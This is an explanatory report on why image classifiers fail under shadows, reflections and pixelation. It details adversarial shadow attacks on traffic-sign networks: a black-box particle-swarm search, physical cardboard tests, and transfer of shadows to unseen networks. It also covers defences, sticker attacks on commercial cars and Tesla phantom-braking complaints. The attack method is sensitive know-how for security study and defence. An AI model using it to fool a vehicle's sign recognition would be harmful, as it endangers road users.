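# Failure modes of image recognition under shadows, reflections and pixelation

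## What shadows, reflections and pixelation do to an image, and how a network reads it

Image recognition is the automatic labelling of what a picture shows. Phones use it to sort photographs, cars use it to find traffic signs and pedestrians, and chatbots use it to answer questions about uploaded pictures. Almost all of these systems are now neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using a large collection of example images.

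Image recognition networks do very well on ordinary photographs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reported a network that correctly labelled 88.55% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 possible labels. Such networks can still fail when a shadow crosses the object, when a mirror or window shows a second copy of it, or when someone reduces the picture to coarse blocks. In each case the object stays the same and only the pixels change. Why these changes can cause errors depends on how a scene turns into pixels and what a network does with them.

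### Brightness, paint and shadow

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds a few numbers for the light that reached that spot on the camera's sensor, usually one each for red, green and blue. Lecture slides on the subject, the University of Illinois' *Light and Shading* (2012), list what goes into such a number: the strength and direction of the light, the shape and material of the surface, light from other surfaces nearby, and the camera's exposure. For a matte surface most of this comes down to one multiplication:

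brightness = reflectance × illumination

Reflectance is the fraction of incoming light that a surface sends back, and illumination is the light that reaches it. Under a single lamp, illumination is the lamp's strength times the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface, so a wall turned 60 degrees away from the lamp gets half the light of a wall that faces it.

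A cast shadow is the darker area on a surface where an object blocks the light. If a shadow cuts the light on a pale surface of reflectance 0.8 to 0.4 of its full strength, the pixel value is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A dark surface of reflectance 0.32 in full light gives the same value, as does a surface of reflectance 0.64 in half light. *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images* (Barrow and Tenenbaum, 1978) states that infinitely many combinations of illumination, reflectance and surface angle fit any one brightness value. Its example is a sheet of black paper in bright sun, which may send more light to the eye than a white sheet in shadow. Black paint reflects roughly 5% of the light and white paint roughly 85%, so this happens once the sun is more than 17 times as strong as the light in the shade.

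People still see the black sheet as black and the white one as white. Barrow and Tenenbaum's explanation is that only some combinations are plausible in the real world. Surfaces tend to have even reflectance, light tends to vary smoothly except at shadow edges, and a surface continues unchanged under a shadow (the bricks on one side of the shadow's edge line up with those on the other). They suggest looking at a painted wall that gets gradually darker towards one end. When its straight edges are in view, the wall looks flat and the darkening looks like fading light. Through a narrow tube that hides the edges and shows only the middle of the wall, it becomes hard to tell fading light from a surface that curves away.

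Edges are ambiguous in the same way as single pixels. Adelson and Pentland distinguish an edge where the paint changes from one where the surface turns and catches the light at another angle. The border of a shadow also produces a jump in brightness. The outline of a dark region doesn't help much either. *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective* (2026) points out that shadows have no stable shape of their own and can look very much like dark surfaces.

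### Mirrors and glass

A reflection is an image of an object seen in a mirror, glass, water or another shiny surface, at a place where the object is not. A matte surface scatters light in all directions, which destroys any image the light carried. Bobick's *Photometry* describes a mirror as sending all the light from one direction off in one other direction, which preserves the image. A flat mirror therefore shows a complete virtual scene, with its own depth and shadows. A chair two metres in front of the glass appears two metres behind it. If the photograph is cropped to the mirror alone, it looks like an ordinary photograph of a chair, flipped left to right. The frame around the mirror, reversed lettering, or the real chair elsewhere in the picture can reveal that no chair stands there.

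Glass is messier, because it lets one scene through and reflects another on top of it. Let T be the brightness of the scene behind the glass, R the brightness of the reflected scene, and r the share of light that the glass reflects. Ignoring the little that the glass absorbs, the image is

I = (1 − r)T + rR

If the scene behind the glass has brightness T = 0.5, the reflection has brightness R = 0.9 and the reflection's weight is r = 0.2, the pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. A scene of 0.7 with a dim reflection of 0.1 gives the same value (0.56 + 0.02), and so does a plain surface of 0.58 without glass. In *Principled Reflection Separation via Nonlinear Superposition and Feature Interaction*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) state the same ambiguity for whole images, where infinitely many pairs of layers explain one photograph.

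The share r is usually small. According to *SIRR-LMM* (2026), most of the light passes through the glass, and reflections become prominent only when light strikes it at a grazing angle. But even a small r can let the reflection outweigh a dark background. A window seen head-on reflects about 8% of the light. If the garden behind it has a brightness of 0.02 at night and the lit room 0.5, the room adds 0.04 to the pixel's brightness and the garden about 0.018.

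The formula above is a simplification. *Single Image Reflection Separation via Dual Prior Interaction Transformer* (2025) traces it from a plain sum, I = T + R, to a version with separate weights for the two layers. The formula above is the special case where those weights add up to one. The paper also describes thick glass, whose two faces each produce a slightly displaced copy of the reflection. *ReflexSplit* (2026) notes that using a single weight for the whole pane is also wrong, because the strength of a reflection varies from place to place.

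Hu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the layers add up only in the sensor's raw data. Cameras then apply a curve that brightens the darker tones, so the layers no longer add up in the finished picture. In the example, the two contributions 0.40 and 0.18 become about 0.67 and 0.46 in the usual sRGB format. Their sum would be 1.13, brighter than white, while the true pixel, 0.58, becomes 0.79. An alternative rule that Hu and colleagues discuss, T + R − TR, gives 0.82, which is closer. The shadow example still holds after this processing, because a curve that acts on each pixel alone keeps equal values equal.

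### Pixelation

Shadows and reflections leave the detail of a scene mostly in place. Pixelation removes it: the procedure replaces each square block of an image by the block's average colour. Consider a patch of 4 by 4 pixels with vertical stripes one pixel wide, white (1) and black (0):

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 8/16 = 0.5, so all sixteen pixels turn the same mid-grey and the stripes vanish. Horizontal stripes or a chequerboard would give the same grey. Eight white and eight black pixels can be arranged in 12,870 ways, all of which produce an identical block after averaging.

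Pixelation also adds edges that were not in the original image. For example, a smooth stretch of wall might brighten by 0.1 per pixel, from 0.1 to 0.8 over eight pixels. With blocks four pixels wide, the left half averages 0.25 and the right half 0.65, so a sharp vertical edge of 0.4 replaces the gradual change. Such edges appear along the block grid throughout the picture, whatever it shows.

Pixelation is closely related to resampling, which means recomputing an image at another size. Downsampling makes the image smaller and upsampling makes it larger. Keeping one averaged value per block downsamples the image, and enlarging the result by repeating each value produces the pixelated picture. Keeping every second pixel instead is worse, because on the stripes above it would keep only the white columns or only the black ones and produce a solid patch that was not in the original. Such false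 patterns are called aliasing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2020) recommend blurring away the detail that the smaller grid cannot hold before discarding pixels, on the grounds that losing information is better than adding false information. Block averaging is a crude form of that blur, and slides from Purdue University (2003) list it as needing little computation but leaving some aliasing.

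Image size also changes what a local pattern represents. In a series of progressively smaller zebra photographs from Brown University teaching material (2019), a dark bar the same number of pixels wide is a hair on the zebra's nose in the largest picture, a stripe in a smaller one and the whole nose in the smallest.

### From pixels to a label or an answer

A classifier is a network that gives a whole image one label from a fixed list. For many years the standard design was the convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. Each filter thus produces a map of where a simple pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The next layer runs filters over those maps and responds to combinations of edges, and later layers combine patterns in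 the same way. Along the way the maps get coarser, and each value depends on a larger area of the image. The last layer turns the final maps into one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

In the shadow example, a first-layer filter that subtracts the brightness on one side of a border from the brightness on the other gives 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 at the edge of the shadow. It also gives 0.48 at a border between pale and dark paint in full light, so its output can't distinguish the two. Later layers cover more of the picture, and the design allows them to use the bricks that continue under the shadow to tell the difference.

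The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced, starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels and patches P pixels wide give N = HW/P² patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3 colours). The network then proceeds as follows:

1. It multiplies each list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position.
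2. It puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.
3. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. The network computes the weights of the mixture from the vectors themselves.
4. After the last layer, a small network converts the class token into one score per label.

A transformer can therefore combine a dark patch with a sunlit one at the far side of the picture in its first layer, where a convolutional network needs several layers. But it has almost no built-in information about the layout of an image, so it must learn from examples which patches lie next to each other. A convolutional network doesn't have to learn this because its filters operate on neighbouring pixels. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformer on ImageNet alone, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that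 of convolutional networks of similar size. It matched or beat them only when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

An object detector locates and labels the objects in an image. It uses the same kind of machinery as a classifier, but it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software around it discards boxes that score below a threshold. Unlike a classifier, it can fail by missing an object altogether or by drawing a box where there is no object.

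A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the usual three parts. A vision encoder, typically a vision transformer, turns patches of the image into vectors. A small network called the projector converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen 2.5 VL, an openly available model, the image vectors sit in the sequence just like those of any other token.

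Most VLMs compress the image before the language model reads it. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14, then averages neighbouring patch vectors to leave 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. This is milder than pixelating the picture with blocks of that size, because the vectors already describe patterns inside the patches before they are averaged, but the fixed number of tokens still limits how much small detail they can carry. Other models first split a large picture into tiles. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives 448 by 448 pixels as an example tile size and 256 as the typical number of tokens per tile. It notes that the encoder processes each tile separately, so only the language model can relate things in different tiles.

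### What training rewards

Training starts from arbitrary weights or those of an earlier network and adjusts them to make the right output more probable. If a classifier assigns probability p to the correct label of a training image, a common penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over all the training images. VLMs are trained in much the same way, with the words of the correct answer in place of the label.

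This penalty depends only on the label or the answer, and has no term for whether a dark region is paint or shadow, or whether a face is real or reflected. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) make this argument about VLMs, whose training never requires them to reproduce the physics of a scene. They contrast VLMs with image generation models, which are trained to produce or edit images and so have to get light and geometry roughly right. Even without that requirement, a network may learn to discount shadows if doing so helps it label photographs, and only tests can show how far it has done so.

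Some networks, unlike ordinary classifiers, are trained explicitly to separate a surface's reflectance from the light falling on it. The network in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) learns to predict reflectance under changing light by training on computer-rendered scenes, where the true reflectance of every point is available. Methods for separating the two in real photographs are still improving. *ReasonX* (2025) cut the error of its starting models by 9 to 25% on a benchmark of human judgements about which of two points has the lighter surface.

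It may instead learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but not in general. As a toy example, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the positions changed it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position. Shape would also have worked, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training images favoured the rule the researchers intended. They add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design treats all positions alike. Photographs also allow shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass, and networks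 that rely on the grass fail to recognise a cow at the beach.

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. The cow on the beach is an example, as is a stop sign under the shadow of a branch if few training photographs had such shadows. To measure the effect repeatably, researchers degrade test images with standard corruptions such as blur, noise or pixelation, usually at graded severities. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the model get it wrong. The same shadow can be a natural shift if a tree cast it or an adversarial example if an attacker searched for the position that does the most damage, so the two kinds of failure have different implications for how often a system will fail in ordinary use.

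### Scores, recognition and understanding

A test score means little without its chance level, the score that guessing would reach: 50% with two options, 33% with three, 20% with five. Guessing is harder to tell from real ability on a small test, because pure guessing on 100 two-option questions scores between 40 and 60% about nineteen times in twenty. A model that answers "yes" to every question of the form "does this shadow look right?" gets half of a balanced test correct without using the picture. To correct for such habits, a two-alternative test shows two images and asks which one is correct, with each pair shown in both orders, so a model that always picks the left-hand image scores exactly 50%. With VLMs, the wording of a question can also give away the answer, so *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* runs each test a second time without the images and reports the difference.

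Recognition here means giving the right label or reading off a visible property, such as the direction in which a shadow points. Understanding means using knowledge of how a scene produces its image to infer what is not shown or reject what is impossible. ShadowBench, the test that Morita and colleagues built, makes nearly the same distinction between reading a shadow and either inferring a missing one or validating a given one.

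Philosophers disagree about what "understanding" means. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reports a common view among epistemologists that understanding something means grasping why it is so, beyond knowing that it is so. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) asks whether a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience could understand anything, and finds that people who answer differently use two different definitions. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives the most practical definition, that a system understands a domain if it can satisfactorily answer the questions that make up the domain. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that such disputes often depend more on which criteria people require than on the evidence.

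The working meaning above follows the practical view and makes no claim about inner experience. However, any finite set of questions may allow shortcuts, so a model could pass a test of understanding in a way the test's designers overlooked. A failed test can also mislead. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* reviews research in which people who reliably identify the colour of a surface under changing light do poorly when asked about the colour of the light itself. A system that cannot describe the light in a scene may therefore still be able to tell paint from shadow, so the two abilities need separate tests.

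## Shadows cast on traffic signs

Trees, poles and buildings shade traffic signs every day, and a car that misreads a sign may speed or brake unexpectedly. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an attacker chooses where the shadow falls. For more than nine signs in ten, they found a shadow that made a neural network output the wrong label. Their two networks were small convolutional classifiers, so the figures are out of date, but researchers still use the method to test newer networks.

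### Choosing where the shadow falls

Earlier attacks on real signs used printed stickers, laser beams or projected patterns. Stickers require access to the sign, and lasers and projections look odd to passersby. An attacker can instead place a piece of cardboard between the sun and the sign, which casts an ordinary-looking shadow without anyone touching the sign.

This experiment uses a black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the network's design or weights but can submit pictures and read the confidence score for each label. Any wrong label counts as a success. The attacker has less than full access to the network, but still more than is realistic for a car on the road, whose confidence scores aren't available to outsiders.

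To simulate a shadow, Zhong and colleagues convert the picture to a colour format called LAB, in which one number per pixel, L, gives the lightness and the other two give the colour. They draw a triangle, and wherever it overlaps the sign they multiply the lightness by a factor k and leave the colour alone:

L′ = k × L

In 400 photographs of real shadows, the shadows multiplied lightness (L) by 0.43 on average, so the main results use that factor. L represents perceived lightness rather than the physical amount of light, so a white surface that drops from L = 100 to L = 43 reflects only about 13% as much light as before.

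Three corners with two coordinates each make six numbers, and the attacker has to find six numbers that produce a wrong label. A common approach is to nudge each number slightly and follow the direction that lowers the score. Zhong and colleagues found that this worked badly, probably because a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it, so the score changes in jumps. They used particle swarm optimisation instead, a method modelled on flocks of birds searching for food:

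1. Start with a group of random triangles, each with its own speed and direction of movement.
2. Shade the sign with each triangle, submit the picture and read the score for the correct label. A lower score is better for the attacker.
3. Move each triangle towards the best position it has had so far and towards the best position that any triangle in the group has had.
4. Repeat until the label is wrong or the search reaches its limit. After a failure, start again with new triangles, up to five times in all.

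Zhong and colleagues ran this search on two standard collections of sign photographs. LISA contains American signs, of which they used the 16 most common types, and GTSRB contains 43 types of German sign. They left out pictures in which the sign was already dark. On clean pictures the two networks were at least 99% accurate. The search found a successful shadow for 98.23% of the LISA signs and 90.47% of the GTSRB signs, after an average of 91 and 127 submitted pictures. Fainter shadows worked less often, with rates of 72.71% and 66.73% at k = 0.70. Nine-sided polygons raised the GTSRB rate to almost 98%, but Zhong and colleagues kept to triangles because they look more natural and are easier to cast.

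A shadow that fools a network on one stored picture may fail once the camera moves. For physical tests, researchers therefore searched for a triangular shadow that worked on average across the original picture and ten altered copies, with random changes to viewpoint, brightness, blur, resolution and shadow strength. They used cardboard to cast the shadow on an American speed limit 25 sign and filmed it while moving the camera towards it. The network mislabelled all 220 frames, 95.91% of them as speed limit 35. In tests in a dark stairwell, with a torch in place of the sun, the network mislabelled 95 to 100% of the frames for each of four speed limit signs.

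The researchers shot the outdoor film to imitate an approaching self-driving car, but they did not drive one. They also drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the test did not check whether a detector could find the sign. The test does show that a real shadow can have the same effect as a simulated one, and can keep that effect as the distance to the sign changes.

### Why a person can still read the sign

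Zhong and colleagues call the attack stealthy because shadows are so common, but they ran no test with human viewers. People can almost certainly read a half-shaded sign, because a shadow changes the illumination but not the reflectance. Suppose the white paint on a sign reflects 80% of the light and the black paint 5%, a ratio of 16 to 1. In a shadow that lets through 13% of the light, the two values fall to 10.4% and 0.65% of full sunlight, but the ratio stays the same. The digits therefore stand out from their background as clearly in the shade as in the sun. Their strokes also continue across the shadow's edge, and the sign keeps its outline.

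A network could use the same cues, but its training doesn't require it to. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) examined saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. In their examples, the network relied on areas inside the sign, but not necessarily on the text or the sign's border. They attribute this to many signs sharing the same few outlines, which makes outlines less useful for telling signs apart during training. A few saliency maps are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the network using a shortcut, such as the shade of a patch of the sign's background.

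### Training on shadows and adding edge maps

The obvious remedy is to train on shadowed signs. Ideally each training picture would carry the worst shadow that a search could find for it, but repeating the search for every picture in every round of training takes too long. Zhong and colleagues instead added a random shadow to each picture. Robustness, the share of signs for which the attack fails, rose from 1.73% to 40.93% on LISA and from 9.53% to 25.57% on GTSRB, while accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The average number of pictures the attacker had to submit per success on LISA also rose, from 91 to 850. The attack still succeeded on most signs, because random shadows rarely fall in the worst place, which the search is designed to find.

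Wang and colleagues kept the random shadows and also gave the network a black-and-white line drawing of the picture's edges, as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. They made the drawing with Canny edge detection, a method from 1986. It blurs the picture slightly, measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and keeps only the pixels where the change is greater than at their neighbours on either side. It then discards pixels whose change is below a lower threshold, keeps those above an upper threshold, and keeps those in between only if they connect to a stronger edge.

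They also tried a threshold map, which marks a pixel white if it is brighter than the weighted average of the 3 by 3 pixels around it, and black otherwise. The table gives the share of GTSRB signs, in per cent, for which the attack failed. (The middle figure for random shadows alone is slightly higher than the one Zhong and colleagues reported.)

| Defence | Dark shadow (k = 0.20) | Average shadow (k = 0.43) | Faint shadow (k = 0.70) |
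|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 9.53 | 33.27 |
| Random shadows in training | 15.89 | 28.38 | 55.30 |
| Random shadows and threshold map | 73.82 | 76.63 | 78.57 |
| Random shadows and edge map | 75.41 | 78.02 | 85.46 |

The network with the edge map also kept 98% accuracy on clean signs. Part of the gain may come from the training, because Wang and colleagues also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted copies of the pictures. But the edges should also help, because a shadow changes the colour channels over the whole area it covers, whereas it changes an ideal line drawing only along the shadow's border and leaves the outlines of the digits in place.

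The shadow's border is an edge too, though, and nothing in a black-and-white drawing distinguishes it from a painted line. Darker shadows make this worse. Wang and colleagues set the two thresholds at 0.67 and 1.33 times the median brightness of the picture. With a median of 120, that gives about 80 and 160. Take a black digit of brightness 30 on a white background of 230, and treat the difference in brightness as the strength of the edge, which is a simplification:

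- In full light the difference is 200, so the digit has a clear outline.
- In a shadow that multiplies both values by 0.43, the difference is 86, and the outline survives only if it connects to a stronger edge.
- At a factor of 0.2 the difference is 40, and the outline disappears.

Meanwhile, the shadow's border on the white background strengthens from 131 to 184, enough to count as an edge by itself. So a dark shadow can erase part of the digit and add a new edge across the sign.

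The results fit this account, since robustness with the edge map falls by ten percentage points from the faintest shadow to the darkest. The threshold map varies less because it compares each pixel only with its neighbours. If a shadow multiplies all their values by the same factor, the comparison doesn't change, except along the shadow's border. Wang and colleagues predicted this difference, but the edge map scored slightly higher at every level of darkness.

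By the same reasoning, dappled shade under a tree should be difficult because it adds many short edges, as should a shadow whose border runs along the stroke of a digit. Wang and colleagues did not test these cases separately. At 78% robustness, the attack still succeeds on more than one sign in five, and they call this result insufficient for a critical task such as sign recognition.

### Ordinary shadows and overall brightness

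All these success rates describe the worst shadow that a search could find, so they don't measure how often the shadow of a branch or a lamp post causes an error. The direct test would be to shade signs at random and count the errors, but Zhong and colleagues report no such count for their original networks. Their average of 91 submitted pictures doesn't give this rate either, because many signs could fail at the first attempt while a few take hundreds.

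In one simulation, researchers placed a virtual piece of cardboard one metre in front of a sign and calculated how the cardboard's shadow would move with the sun. They aimed to cause an error at 8:30 in the morning and tracked eight German speed limit signs from 8:25 to 8:35. In the example described in detail, the network read a speed limit 30 sign correctly until 8:28:07, then as 80, then briefly as 20, and correctly again after 8:30:52. The sun moves less than one degree across the sky in that time. For the eight signs, the errors lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes.

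A small shift of the shadow restored the right label, even with a fragile network and a shadow designed to fool it. This suggests that many positions are harmless. But a real tree's shadow passes through many positions as it moves across a sign for hours, so brief accidental errors remain possible.

Some figures that appear to measure the effect of ordinary shade measure something else, such as overall brightness. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) made 24 versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, multiplying every red, green and blue value in a version by the same number. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, fell from 85.75% on the originals to 59.60% at one of the settings. The experiment added no shadows, and no region of a picture became darker relative to the rest.

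ResNet50's score of 59.60% came from brightening the images, not darkening them. Hu and colleagues multiplied all pixel values by 2.6 and capped them at 255, the highest value the format allows. Every value above 98 therefore became 255, which erased the detail in the brighter parts of the picture. At the darkest setting, which halved the values, ResNet50 still scored 79.99%. AlexNet, an older network from 2012, lost more at that setting, falling from 71.61% to 58.34%.

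Halving the pixel values of a white surface reduces its lightness to about 0.53 of its original level. At a similar degree of darkening, k = 0.55, Zhong and colleagues' search succeeded on more than 84% of signs, whereas darkening the whole picture lowered ResNet50's accuracy by less than six percentage points. The comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differ, but it suggests that the shadow's position and the contrast it creates cause most of the errors.

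### Newer networks and newer defences

The attack still works on more recent classifiers. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested two such classifiers on shadowed GTSRB signs. The accuracy of YOLOv5-cls, the classifier version of a popular object detector, fell from 94.88% on clean signs to 55.82% on shadowed ones. The accuracy of a small vision transformer fell from 96.20% to 23.12%, so replacing convolutions with attention does not by itself prevent the failure.

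Training on attacked examples helped the two classifiers much less than Zhong and colleagues' results suggest. YOLOv5-cls's accuracy rose to 69% on attacked signs but fell to 74% on clean ones, and the transformer's rose to 60% but fell to 68%. Both classifiers then misread more than a quarter of clean signs, so this defence does more harm than good unless attacks are very common.

Two vision-language models (VLMs) did far better on the same task. After training on traffic signs, NVILA stayed near 98% on shadowed signs and Qwen-VL near 83%. Without that training, the six VLMs in the study scored only 1 to 31%, even on clean signs. VLMs are also large, so they may be too slow for a car, which has perhaps a quarter to half a second to process each image.

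*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tries to transfer some of this robustness to small networks. A VLM first writes a description of each type of sign, such as "octagonal red sign; mandatory stop", and a text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors. During training, an extra penalty pushes the small network's vector for a picture towards the vector for the correct sign's description. A second penalty uses the similarity between sign names to make the network treat some mistakes as closer to the truth than others. The text part is not needed after training, so the network runs as fast as before.

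The 2026 experiment also shows whether a shadow fitted to one network fools another. The researchers searched for shadows against the older GTSRB and LISA networks, then showed the same pictures to four newer networks that had trained only on clean signs:

| Newer network | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, shadowed | GTSRB, shadowed, with text training | LISA, clean | LISA, shadowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
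| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 61.4 | 73.9 | 99.3 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 98.6 | 58.4 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 98.7 | 60.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 68.1 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 60.2 |

The first two of the four networks are convolutional and the last two are transformers. Without the text training, all four lost between 28 and 40 percentage points to shadows that were not tailored to them. Networks of quite different design must therefore share some weak spots, so an attacker could prepare a shadow on a freely available network without access to the one in the car.

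The text training raised accuracy on GTSRB by 3 to 12.5 points. The content of the descriptions mattered, because training ResNet-18 with irrelevant text lowered its accuracy on shadowed signs by 6.4 points. The improved networks still misclassified about a quarter to a third of the shadowed GTSRB signs, and the researchers left testing attacks tailored to those networks for future work. Their only physical test used printed patches rather than shadows.

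Both papers by this group also report that older defences, such as compressing the picture before classification, mostly fail against shadows. However, the 2025 paper lists losses of 3.71, 8.26 and 11.79 points on shadowed signs for YOLOv5-cls with label smoothing, dropout and JPEG compression, and the 2026 paper lists the same three losses for ResNet-18. Two different networks are very unlikely to match that closely, so one of the tables may contain an error.

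Another defence leaves the network unchanged and gives it more pictures. In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) digitally added shadows to Google Street View pictures of five American signs, and the old LISA network mislabelled all five. It labelled the stop sign as a pedestrian crossing with 85% confidence. They then retrieved three older pictures of each sign from the same spot. The network labelled all of these correctly, so a majority vote that included the attacked picture gave the right label for every sign.

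Five signs are a small sample, and new or temporary signs have no earlier photographs to consult. The approach does have one advantage, because a shadow on a sign today can't alter a photograph from 2016.

### Tests on commercial cars

To read signs, a car uses more than a network that labels one cropped picture. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. The researchers printed subtly altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a production car in real driving. This proved that an attack was possible, but not that it would work on other cars.

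In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars. To protect the manufacturers, they reveal only that the four are among five models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. They reproduced three published sticker attacks that aim to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the camera, then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Every car recognized the unaltered signs correctly in every run.

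Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign worked, a rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar academic networks. The typical car was therefore much harder to fool than expected from the laboratory results, but two attacks on the stop sign fooled one car from a leading brand in all three runs.

Part of the difference seems to come from memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it works 90% of the time and there are ten independent moments, the chance that it works at all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because the car needs to detect one only once.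 If the car detects a fake sign 10% of the time, the chance of at least one detection in ten such moments is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less.

Neither test on commercial cars used shadows, so it is unknown whether the shadow results carry over to cars. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that they carry over to newer networks, at least on cropped pictures. The sticker results suggest that the success rate would be much lower on cars, with exceptions for particular models. A car's memory of signs could weaken or strengthen a shadow attack, because these attacks usually aim to make the car misread a sign rather than miss it. A car that reads the sign correctly from a distance may keep that reading when the shadow takes effect closer up. But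 if the first reading is wrong, the car may store the wrong speed limit and display it after passing the sign.

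## Unexpected braking in Tesla cars, 2021 to 2026

The cause of an error is much harder to establish in ordinary traffic than in the sign experiments, where researchers placed the shadows themselves. From 2021, many owners of Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars reported sudden braking on the highway with nothing in the lane ahead. This became known as phantom braking, and owners and journalists often blamed shadows, especially under bridges. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated for more than four years. It found that many complaints mentioned shadows on the road, but it closed the case without naming a cause.

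### How a false detection makes a car brake

The complaints concern adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver chooses and slows behind slower traffic. Tesla sells it by itself and as part of two larger packages, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also steer. The driver remains responsible in all three cases.

Tesla doesn't publish its software, but an automatic braking system has to detect objects, estimate their distance and speed, decide which ones are in the car's path, and brake if the car would otherwise hit one. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (31 metres per second) and the network mistakes a dark band on the road 80 metres ahead for a stationary vehicle. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, here 31²/160, or about 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. If the false object disappears after one second because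 the view has changed, the car has already slowed by about 13 mph.

Such errors can be very rare per picture and still bother drivers. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so at one false detection per million pictures, one would occur roughly every nine hours. Requiring an object to appear in several pictures in a row removes most random errors. It helps less against a shadow, which stays in view for seconds and may fool the network in every picture. Designers can also raise the confidence score needed for braking, but the car will then react too late to some real vehicles.

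Radar can check what the camera detects. It sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them, and a shadow on the road doesn't change the echo. A car that brakes only when radar and camera agree would therefore not brake for the shadow. But radar also produces false alarms. A metal bridge returns a strong echo, and a radar that measures height poorly can confuse the bridge with a stopped vehicle underneath it.

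Tesla used both cameras and radar until May 2021, when it began producing some cars without radar. Not Tesla App's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking' complaints* explains that these cars rely on cameras alone for steering and cruise control. Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the reason that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave at the time: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, so Musk was claiming that radar added more error than information.

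### The investigation

Complaints rose a few months after the change. Drive Tesla Canada, a news site for owners, counted 107 complaints to NHTSA from November 2021 to January 2022, up from 34 in the previous 22 months. On 16 February 2022 the regulator opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), summarises complaints of rapid braking at highway speed that could occur "without warning, at random, and often repeatedly in a single drive cycle".

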